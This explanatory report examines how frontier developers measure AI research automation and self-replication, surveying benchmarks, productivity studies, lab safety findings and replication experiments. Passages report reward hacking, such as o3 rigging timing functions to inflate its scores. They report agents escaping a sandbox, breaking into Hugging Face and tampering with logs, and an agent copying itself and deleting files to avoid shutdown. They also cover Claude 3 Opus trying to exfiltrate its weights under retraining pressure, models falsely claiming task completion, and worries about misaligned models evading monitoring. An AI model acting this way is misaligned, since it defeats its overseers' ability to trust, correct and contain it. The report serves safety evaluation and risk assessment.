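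Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the overall rate of progress. Outside researchers would struggle to detect that doubling, because their estimates of the normal pace of one of the main components of progress differ by a factor of 1.8. Companies have better data, but Chan and colleagues describe what the companies publish as incomplete and uneven. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI models for research.

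The argument is therefore sound for the substitution definitions, under which a developer asks whether a model can do a researcher's job, but much weaker for the acceleration definitions.

### Research automation points to a clear safeguard

The last argument is that developers have a clearer response to research automation than to replication. A model that can do AI research is extremely valuable to a thief, who could use it to build more powerful models without first recruiting expert researchers. The obvious response is to protect the weights, and security specialists already know a lot about how to do this. It is less obvious what a developer should do about replication by a misaligned model. If criminals are the concern, Google DeepMind has judged that fairly modest security is enough.

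Clymer and colleagues describe several other dangers of automated research, which could arise even if the weights are never stolen. A misaligned model might hide dangerous knowledge or goals in the data used to train its successor. It might falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report bad behaviour by another model it was assigned to check. It might also divert chips meant for ordinary experiments to its own research, such as finding ways around the company's monitoring.

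Their recommendations reflect this. They want a company's staff to understand in detail how its models are trained and tested, and to have tools that can detect AI agents misusing its computers, by the time such agents do most of its research and engineering. If AI could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities by improving itself, they want the company to tell its government quickly about new dangers and to protect its software against very well-funded attackers. Only the last of these four measures is about theft.

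The Hugging Face incident shows how much can go wrong without anyone stealing a model. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had roughly 1,200 internal agents working on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Stronger barriers around the test environment might have stopped them, but a company could protect its weights well and still leave that environment poorly sealed.

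The need to protect weights also does not clearly favour research automation over replication. Clymer and colleagues want security that can stop thieves from stealing an AI system's software and stop the system from copying it out. A developer would take the same measure to prevent a commercial model from replicating. A company that had already secured its weights because of research automation would have much less need for a separate replication threshold, but only if its models became good at research before they became good at escaping.

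Protecting weights does not stop an open-weight model from replicating, and it may not be enough for other models either. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that spread by copying a personality, such as their instructions and memories, instead of the underlying model's weights. Such an agent could keep using a commercial model through an ordinary customer account while the weights stayed in the developer's data centre. The developer could close the account once it noticed, as OpenAI could have done with the copies in ARC's test of GPT-4. To stop the agent from spreading, the developer would need to monitor how customers use the model, and it could do nothing if the agent had already moved to an open-weight model.

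## How research automation is measured, and what the measurements show

Developers rely on narrow evidence of research automation because they can't let a model run a whole laboratory for a year to see whether progress doubles. The easiest evidence to collect comes from short research exercises that a computer can mark. Staff productivity and the pace of progress are closer to what the thresholds describe, but they are harder to measure and to attribute to AI. By 2026 many of the exercises had become too easy for models, and companies were relying more on judgement.

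### Research exercises

METR's RE-Bench (Wijk, Lin et al., 2024) compares AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning problems. One is to make a program run faster on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used for AI, and another is to predict the best settings for a large model from experiments on small ones. Each problem comes with a working but mediocre solution. An agent that fails to improve on it scores 0, and one that matches a strong solution by the problem's author scores 1.

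Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at these problems. With a total of two hours, the best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and about twice as high with 32 hours. The larger totals could be split across several attempts, with only the best one counted, so the experts' 32-hour score was the best of four eight-hour attempts.

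The agents wrote and tested code much faster than people but gained less from extra time. An expert might spend the first hour reading unfamiliar code. Someone who compared them only at two hours would have concluded that AI had overtaken the experts. Since real research projects take weeks or months, the results at 32 hours were the better guide to whether AI could replace a researcher.

Even with a 32-hour time limit, RE-Bench tasks are easier than an AI researcher's job. Somebody has already chosen the problem, the code is small, and the agent can usually find out within minutes whether a change helped. The agent doesn't have to share computers with other teams or decide, three months into a project, that it isn't working.

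A model can also get a high score by cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, the model successfully tampered with the scoring of the GPU problem in 5 of 24 runs, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. In some of those runs it replaced the timing functions, so its program appeared to finish almost instantly. Across all METR's tasks, o3 attempted such cheating about 1% of the time. Testers can catch it by reading the high-scoring solutions, but doing so loses part of the benefit of automatic scoring.

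OpenAI built two larger exercises. *MLE-bench* (2024) consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the best predictive model. The agent trains a model on the competition's data and submits predictions, and the benchmark compares its result with those of the human entrants. In 2024, the best agent, running on OpenAI's o1-preview, did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 17% of the competitions, or 34% when it had eight attempts at each. By early 2026, the best agents were winning medals in more than half.

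Kaggle competitions resemble the work of an ordinary data scientist more than that of a frontier AI laboratory. *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) comes closer to research. It tests whether an agent can reproduce the main results of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The work is divided into 8,316 small requirements, which a language model marks one by one. The best agent met 21% of them, weighted by importance. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhD students scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for o1. As in RE-Bench, the agent started faster but the humans later overtook it.

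Reproducing a paper leaves out the hardest part of writing one, finding an idea that works. The test also becomes less reliable over time. The papers date from 2024, so newer models may well have seen them in training, as well as the original code and other people's attempts to reproduce the results.

Companies can avoid this problem by using private material. OpenAI tests models on real changes that its staff made to its code. It restores the code to its state before a change, gives the model a written description of what to do, and runs hidden tests on the result. OpenAI reported that o3 completed 44% of these tasks. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a second internal test, made up of 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5, released four months after o3, solved about 2% of them.

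The 44% and 2% scores belong to different models, but the difference is still informative because the tests require different kinds of work. In the test on code changes, a person has already worked out what the software needs and written it down, whereas the test on delays requires the model to find out why something went wrong, which can involve a subtle fault in a training run that nobody anticipated. A company could therefore automate nearly all its coding and still need people to diagnose such problems.

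Anthropic's tests also became too easy. In one, a model had to speed up a GPU program, and Anthropic judged a 300-fold speed-up equivalent to about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, more than double its result with the standard one, so tests with the standard scaffold had missed much of its ability. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests for research automation, and that these tests could no longer help rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

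Google DeepMind was still using RE-Bench in November 2025. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro did better than earlier models but remained well below the company's alert threshold. Tests like these are still useful for weak models, because a model that can't speed up a small program can't run a laboratory, but passing them doesn't show that a model can.

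### How long a task a model can finish

Scores on different sets of exercises are hard to compare, so METR developed a measure called the time horizon (Kwa, West et al., *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). METR pays skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the tasks took people. The time horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate on this curve is 50%.

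A model with a time horizon of 12 hours can therefore do about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, though it might finish them in 20 minutes. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works reliably for 12 hours, since it fails about half of those tasks.

METR's curve can be written as

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*k*

where *h* is the time horizon, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as their time horizon. Odds of 80% are 4 to 1, so 5^*k* = 4 and *k* is about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 2.4 hours, 35% of those that take 24 hours, and about 26% of those that take a 40-hour week.

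The time horizons below come from METR's tests. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
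| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The time horizon METR measured rose tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling about every six months. It then rose 18-fold in the 14 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every three and a half months. METR revised its set of tasks during this period, so small differences mean little, but the overall growth is still large.

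The last figure in the table is much less certain than the others. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours, and later revised the estimate. The interval was so wide because the model could complete nearly all of the test's tasks, and when only a few remain unsolved, success on two or three more can add many hours to the estimate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) explains that developers making safety decisions had been able to treat a low score as an upper limit on what a model could do, but that by early 2026 METR's tasks no longer provided one.

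METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay experts to spend weeks on each one, and the work would be hard to score automatically. Tasks that can be scored automatically tend to have clear instructions and few surprises. In a company, a 12-hour job often depends on a conversation from last month, or on knowing which colleague's code is unreliable. A model that replaced a researcher would have to use this kind of knowledge too, and its time horizon is weak evidence of whether it can.

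### Choosing which experiment to run

Because chips for experiments are scarce, a model that chose better experiments could speed up progress even if it wrote no code. Researchers call the ability to choose good experiments "taste". Until recently, many people expected it to be one of the last research skills AI would learn, because there is no quick way to score it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests research taste separately from programming. Claude Opus 5.5 was given eight open-ended AI research tasks. It designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the model with the best human attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with the computing power used for experiments.

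They also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a roughly tenfold gain by October 2026. On that trend, the best models were less than a quarter as efficient as the best experts in December 2025 and matched them in the summer of 2026.

This efficiency gain is more directly relevant to acceleration than another gain in coding would be. At 2.3 times the efficiency, a researcher needs about 43% as much computing power to get the same result. In the earlier example of a 100-day project with 40 days of waiting for training runs, the wait might fall to about 17 days.

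However, the result covers only eight tasks, and the experts were outsiders who lacked the years a company's own researchers have spent learning which methods fail on its systems. Someone else had also chosen the tasks, and much of a senior researcher's value lies in deciding which tasks are worth doing. A mistake in that decision can waste far more computing power than a badly designed experiment.

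Other tests are meant to measure taste by having models choose between ideas. Anthropic built one called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each with a verdict from experienced researchers on which was better. At first the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After Anthropic had them discuss their scores and kept only the confident ones, agreement with other researchers rose to 68%. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the final verdicts 77% of the time.

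Claude Fable 5, the best model Anthropic tested, agreed with 60% of the researchers' verdicts when it reasoned at greatest length and 48% when it reasoned least. With only 92 pairs, chance could easily move a score by five points in either direction. The model therefore seems to have been below human level, but how far below is unclear. A model with better taste than the researchers would also lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them.

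*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* uses citations instead of expert opinion. Its benchmark, TastyBench, ranks 200 papers from early 2024 by how fast they accumulated citations, and a model has to predict which approaches would prove useful. Citations are a real outcome, but famous authors and fashionable subjects also attract them, so a model could do well by learning what other researchers like to cite.

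Anthropic has also compared models with its own staff in real research sessions. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, reports that judges preferred the next step proposed by Claude Opus 4.7 to the researcher's own in 50% of cases, and the step proposed by Claude Mythos in 60%. This comparison is closer to actual work than a list of proposals is. But a next step is a small decision, and it can look sensible before anyone has tested whether it works.

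These results conflict partly because they concern different decisions. The evidence that AI can now choose efficient experiments for a given question is much stronger than the evidence that it can choose the question.

### Whether AI makes researchers faster

A model that does well on all these tests might still not save a company much time, because people have to explain what they want, check the result and fix the mistakes. Productivity studies include the time spent on this work.

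The best-known trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, involved 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

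The trial was small, used AI tools from early 2025, and studied programmers who knew their projects so well that they had unusually little to gain from help. The finding about self-assessment may be less out of date. The programmers thought tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI as without it, but they took 1.19 times as long, so the estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5. Someone who made the same error and reported working 50% faster with AI would actually be working no faster.

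METR began a larger trial later that year. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that programmers from the original trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither result was clearly different from no effect. Many programmers had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and others had declined to take part. The trial had probably lost the people and tasks for which AI was most useful, so the true gain was probably larger.

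That problem gets worse as AI improves. A trial needs a group that works without AI, and a company is unlikely to make half of its highly paid researchers give up their main tool for a month, which leaves surveys, despite their weaknesses.

In Anthropic's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), staff said that they used Claude for about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. They also said that they would not otherwise have done about 27% of the work they did with Claude. Some of this extra work may have been valuable, such as an experiment that had been too tedious to set up, but some was presumably minor, such as improving the look of a chart. A survey that counts both as output will overstate how much AI speeds up the development of the next model.

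The estimates rose quickly in 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from the spring, estimates that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later. Anthropic's own staff reported larger gains from Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced that April. Their estimates varied widely but averaged a roughly fourfold increase in productivity over working without AI.

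The forum estimate is for how much faster a sequence of engineering work gets done, while the staff were judging their productivity in general. If the staff overestimated by as much as METR's programmers had, a fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. But METR's programmers had misjudged a small effect on familiar work, so the same correction probably doesn't apply to a model that can do a day's programming unattended.

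Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in staff productivity would fall far short of doubling progress, which would require a gain roughly ten times larger. This very high figure depends on how much Anthropic thinks experiments and computing power hold its researchers back. If models become good at saving experimental computing power, as *TasteVal* suggests, the required gain could be much smaller.

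### Whether progress has sped up

To measure the pace of AI progress, researchers need a scale for comparing models released several years apart. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used, allows this because it can rely on newer, harder benchmarks as old ones become too easy.

On this index, the pace of progress had already nearly doubled before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted held-back results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

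Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. People developed that method, so a company that had treated any near-doubling of progress as proof of automation would have raised a false alarm in 2024.

The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. Anthropic now looks for progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. If the baseline is the rate since 2024, progress would have to be about 3.8 times as fast as in 2022 and 2023 (1.9 × 2).

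By April 2026, Anthropic had plotted its models on its own version of the index, and they lay close to a straight line until Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86, if the steeper line started at Claude Opus 4.5. If it started at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

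The same data put Anthropic either just below a doubling of the pace of progress or far above it, depending on which model it took as the start. The higher figure is weak evidence because it relies on two models released only two months apart, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher, a gain that would previously have taken about six months. One unusually successful model can produce a jump like that without any lasting change in the pace.

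Anthropic did not conclude that it had crossed its threshold, which requires automation to be a substantial cause of the improvement. It investigated and attributed the advances it could identify to its human researchers, working without much help from the weaker models available at the time. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without knowing what the advances were, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep them secret.

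Google DeepMind published its most detailed evidence on research automation in October 2026, in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. The report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved.

The coding figures show heavy AI use alongside frequent human involvement. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI produced more than 75% of the company's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI input rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes. If the 91% and 88% figures cover the same changes, at least 79% of them involved both heavy AI input and a person (91 + 88 − 100 =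 79).

Meanwhile, Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment. The share of code written by AI doubled in five months while the rate of progress held steady, which is strong evidence that this share is a poor measure of progress.

Speeding up one part of AI development a lot can have little effect on the whole. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve coding agent made a key part of Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. A 23% increase in speed reduces the time for that part by about 19%, so the part must have taken up about 5% of total training time.

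In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to give a different account in an interview with the *Financial Times*. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. As Faisal points out, "recursive self-improvement" was the *Financial Times*'s summary, not a direct quotation, and the interview gave no figure for how much it had helped.

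The two accounts may be compatible. If AI is a major factor in progress that would otherwise have slowed down, the index would keep rising at its old rate. The company had also released three more Gemini 4 models since Argon, so Kavukcuoglu may have been describing something newer. But the four models released in five weeks differ in speed and depth, so their number reflects how often the company releases products rather than four generations of progress.

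The report deserves more weight for now, because it at least compares progress with a past trend. Kavukcuoglu also has to justify the nearly $205 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is spending on AI infrastructure this year, and a story about self-improving AI helps him do that. Earlier in November he had said that AI agents controlled only a small part of the computing power used to train the next Gemini generation.

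Outsiders have often used training computation to track AI progress because they can estimate it from chips and electricity. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

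If Kaplan is right, an outsider watching data centres could miss a large acceleration, and it would take less automation to produce one. On Anthropic's 2024 estimates, software accounted for about 60% of normal progress, so it would have to advance 2.7 times as fast for the overall rate to double. If software accounted for 80%, it would have to advance only 2.25 times as fast (0.2 + 0.8 × 2.25 = 2). Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to discover better algorithms.

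### From scores to judgement

By February 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff for its decision on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolds and tools. In the final count, none thought it could.

Five of them had at first given answers that suggested the opposite. Anthropic thought some of these answers were inconsistent with what the same people had said elsewhere in the survey, so it contacted all five. Each had either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company may well have been right about the model, but the procedure was weak. Staff who had said no could also have misread the question, and following up with only the people who said yes can only reduce the number of yes answers.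 The respondents also worked for the company that would have to pay for stronger safeguards.

Two months later, Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was also below the research threshold, though it was less confident than it had been for any earlier model. It argued that the model was not close to replacing its research staff, especially senior staff, and that AI had not caused the jump in its index. Anthropic did consider its separate sabotage threshold to apply to Mythos Preview and some earlier models.

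OpenAI has relied more on test scores. Its Safety Advisory Group found o3 below "High" for AI self-improvement in April 2025, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. High is roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and the finding that models fall below it has become harder to reconcile with what staff at AI companies say about their work. The classification depends largely on whether an assistant counts as "mid-career" if it codes very well but can't find the cause of a failed training run.

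| Company | Model | Date | Finding on research automation | Main grounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Below its threshold | Staff judgement and the causes of recent progress |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | No significant end-to-end acceleration; some components automated | Its record of internal AI use and its capability index |
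| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Below "High" | Tests of research and engineering tasks |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released considerably stronger models since the dates in the table, so their findings don't cover all the models now in use.

Judgement has an advantage over the old tests because a researcher who has worked with a model for a month knows things about it that no benchmark records, such as whether it gives up on a problem too early or invents a reason for a strange result. But another company's staff might judge the same model differently. In its current policy, Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and says that outside bodies should ideally decide whether a developer's argument is adequate. Until they do, the company that wants to release a model also interprets the evidence about it.

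AI models are also starting to produce the evidence for risk assessments. Anthropic plans to record all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for problems, including bad behaviour by AI systems. Anthropic warns in its policy that by the time a model crosses the research threshold, AI might be doing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and might be capable of manipulating that analysis. In 2025, o3 manipulated a measurement on a small scale by changing the clock that was supposed to time its work.

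## What replication tests have found since, and who still requires them

Researchers at Fudan University, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group Palisade kept testing replication after developers began to drop it, and Anthropic returned to the subject in October 2026. Models have become far better at steps they failed in 2023. By 2026, some could break into a weakly protected computer, install a working copy of themselves, and have the copy do the same to another machine. But none of these tests required a model to earn money for its own servers or to survive for long while people tried to shut it down.

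### The Fudan experiments

In the December 2024 experiment, the Fudan researchers placed each agent in a folder containing its own weights and code and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". According to *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, the agent running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 made a working copy in nine of ten trials, and the one running on Llama 3.1 did so in five. In one failed trial, the agent suspected that another program was blocking its copy, and it terminated itself by shutting down the program running its own model.

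The researchers made the task harder in March 2025 and gave it to agents running on 32 open models. The agent now had to log in to a service that assigned it a separate environment on the same server. It then had to move its files there, find and install missing software, and start both the model and the scaffold. A trial counted as a success only if the copy responded to a greeting. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that 11 of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. One of the 11 had only 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer.

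The Fudan researchers concluded that OpenAI and Google had failed to draw out their models' full abilities. The models tested at Fudan had replicated themselves, while OpenAI's o1 had not, despite ranking well above them on public leaderboards. The suspicion is reasonable, since OpenAI had published little about the scaffold it used.

However, the two companies' tasks differed from Fudan's. The Fudan agents were given login details in their instructions and a script for starting the model in their folder. OpenAI's agent had to set up an unfamiliar model on a cloud machine and connect it to the web. Fudan's task was harder in one respect, because the copy had to be a complete agent, whereas OpenAI required only a working language model. The results therefore can't show how much of the gap came from better elicitation and how much from an easier task.

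The researchers also tried three more alarming scenarios with one of the models. In one, they asked the agent to read a notice about an upgrade that would permanently shut it down, and to "try to maintain the system's persistent operation". The agent copied itself to another machine, though nobody had mentioned copying. Making a copy is a fairly natural way to follow that instruction, so the behavior was less spontaneous than it sounds. In another scenario, the target machine had too little disk space, and the agent deleted files there to make room for itself. This is a small example of both adaptation and the damage an agent can do when its only instruction is to finish a task.

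### RepliBench

AISI took the opposite approach in April 2025 and tested the parts of replication separately. Its *RepliBench* has 20 families of tasks, divided among four parts of replication (resources, weights, installation and upkeep). To avoid harming anyone, AISI simulated outside services where it could. In one family, for example, the agent must sign up for a cloud account and pass imitation email and text-message checks.

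AISI tested seven leading models. The best, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* identifies as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. It scored above 50% on nine families when given the hardest versions of the tasks.

These scores are easy to misread, because they give the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its score is

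1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A model needs a *p* of only about 6.7% to score 50%, so it can reach that score while failing more than nine times in ten. This scoring method suits steps that an agent can easily retry, such as installing software. It is less suitable for steps where a failure has consequences. For example, a bank that catches one forged passport may check the next more carefully.

The models rented machines and handled cryptocurrency well, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They all failed an identity check that required a convincing photograph and a matching identity document. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably and to get weights out past the more realistic defences.

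Some of these failures may understate what the models could do. AISI saw some models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, and others refuse to continue once they noticed the environment was simulated. It also expected the identity check to become much easier for models with better image generation. AISI treats failure on some of the parts as evidence that a model probably can't replicate, but not success on all of them as proof that it can.

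AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 task families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on less than 5% of these tasks, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded on more than 60%. The leading models were still better at the early stages of obtaining money and computers than at installing copies and keeping control of the machines. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where an agent has to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing.

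*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) treats the larger Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. Under its rules, conflicting studies cancel out, so it rates the overall evidence on replication "speculative".

The two sets of results are compatible, because a model may be able to install itself when it has the files and a login but be unable to open a bank account. They conflict only if replication is treated as a single yes-or-no ability. The review also covers only models released up to mid-2025, so it omits the largest improvements.

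### Complete runs in 2026

In May 2026, Palisade published the first test in which a model had to break into a computer and replicate onto it. The researchers built a website with a deliberate security flaw and hosted it on a machine with enough computing power to run a large model. They gave the agent the site's address and a single instruction. The agent had to find the flaw, gain control of the machine, copy a model and its scaffold onto it, and get the copy to respond.

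| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Runs it refused | Working copies in the other runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 14% | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 10% | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 33% | 0 of 85 (0%) |
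| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 56% | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 62% | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 19% | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's Qwen instead. The agents' scores indicate what open models may soon be able to do, but do not show that Claude or GPT could copy itself out of its developer's data centre.

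Claude's difficulty came after it broke in. Opus 4.5 took control of the target in all 37 runs it didn't refuse and started the software that serves the model in 26 of them, but the copy responded in only six. GPT-4o had failed in a similar way in 2024, when it left a web server running with no language model behind it. Opus 4.6, released three months after Opus 4.5, got a response in 29 of 36 runs, a sudden jump of the kind all-or-nothing scores are prone to.

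Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. The Fudan researchers had managed this on a single device in 2024 by telling an agent to pass the instruction on to its copy. Palisade started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it spread to three more in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy breaking into the next machine. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers stopped it after the third copy. The run shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is reliable. If each step succeeded a third of the time, as in the main test, three in a row would succeed only about 4% of the time (0.33³ ≈ 0.04).

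The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw that led to a password for the whole machine, and none had the monitoring or other defences a company would normally have. Palisade thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding poorly protected machines that also have the expensive chips needed to run a model.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied cheap household devices to examine whether an agent needs such chips at all. They connected 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them, as Saxton (2026) describes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. The model produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a reply of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, takes about 43 minutes.

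In a separate test on eight emulated devices, a stronger model, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight in four of five trials. The devices had no login check, so Zhou and Freeman regard the result as an upper bound. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. So no single model both ran on the TV boxes and spread reliably. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think copies on such devices might take days to double in number but would be hard to stop, because there would be no central place to switch them off.

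All these researchers told their agents to spread, or at least to stay running. There is much less evidence that models would do so unprompted. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by late 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites experiments in which models did try under particular pressures. In one, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In Palisade's tests, models often refused the task, but they did so inconsistently, and their refusals depended on how the researchers worded it.

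### Which steps models can now do

The tests of 2023 and 2024 left out several steps, so some of the newer results have nothing earlier to compare them with.

| Step | Tests of 2023 and 2024 | Later tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get money | GPT-4 was ineffective at acquiring resources | Some success at persuading simulated people to pay (2025) |
| Rent a computer | Testers supplied the account | Good results on simulated services (2025) |
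| Pass an identity check | Testers supplied the account | All models failed (April 2025) |
| Obtain protected weights | A public model stood in for them | Models struggled against realistic defences (April 2025) |
| Install a working copy | GPT-4o scored 0% | Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs it didn't refuse (2026) |
| Have the copy make another copy | Two open models did it on a single device (December 2024) | Three copies in succession, on separate machines (2026) |
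| Keep copies running | GPT-4 was ineffective at avoiding shutdown | Still among the weakest areas (summer 2025) |

Installation has changed the most. Testers relied on this step most heavily in 2023 and 2024, but developers can no longer cite failure on it as an easy argument that a leading model is safe. The remaining failures in the table date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, particularly at generating images, so current models might well pass the identity check.

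Palisade's agents avoided the steps that involve money by taking over other people's computers. Researchers have therefore shown that an agent can break into a computer and set up a working copy, at least against easy targets, but not that it can earn the money to run itself, as developers had envisioned. Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold, for example, applied only to copies on rented hardware. A complete test would have one agent earn an income, open an account, rent a server, install itself and keep paying the bills.

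The other large gap in these tests is resistance from defenders. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) does a little to address this with a scenario in which an automated process periodically shuts down services to free up computers. But a scheduled process is much easier to deal with than a security team that is looking for the agent and can adapt. Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because a realistic test would be irresponsible.

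### Who still names replication as a danger

Few of the documents that name replication as a danger have any legal force. The strongest is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. Loss of control is broader than replication, but Uuk and colleagues include replication among eight properties that could contribute to it. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties bind developers of the most capable models whether or not they sign.

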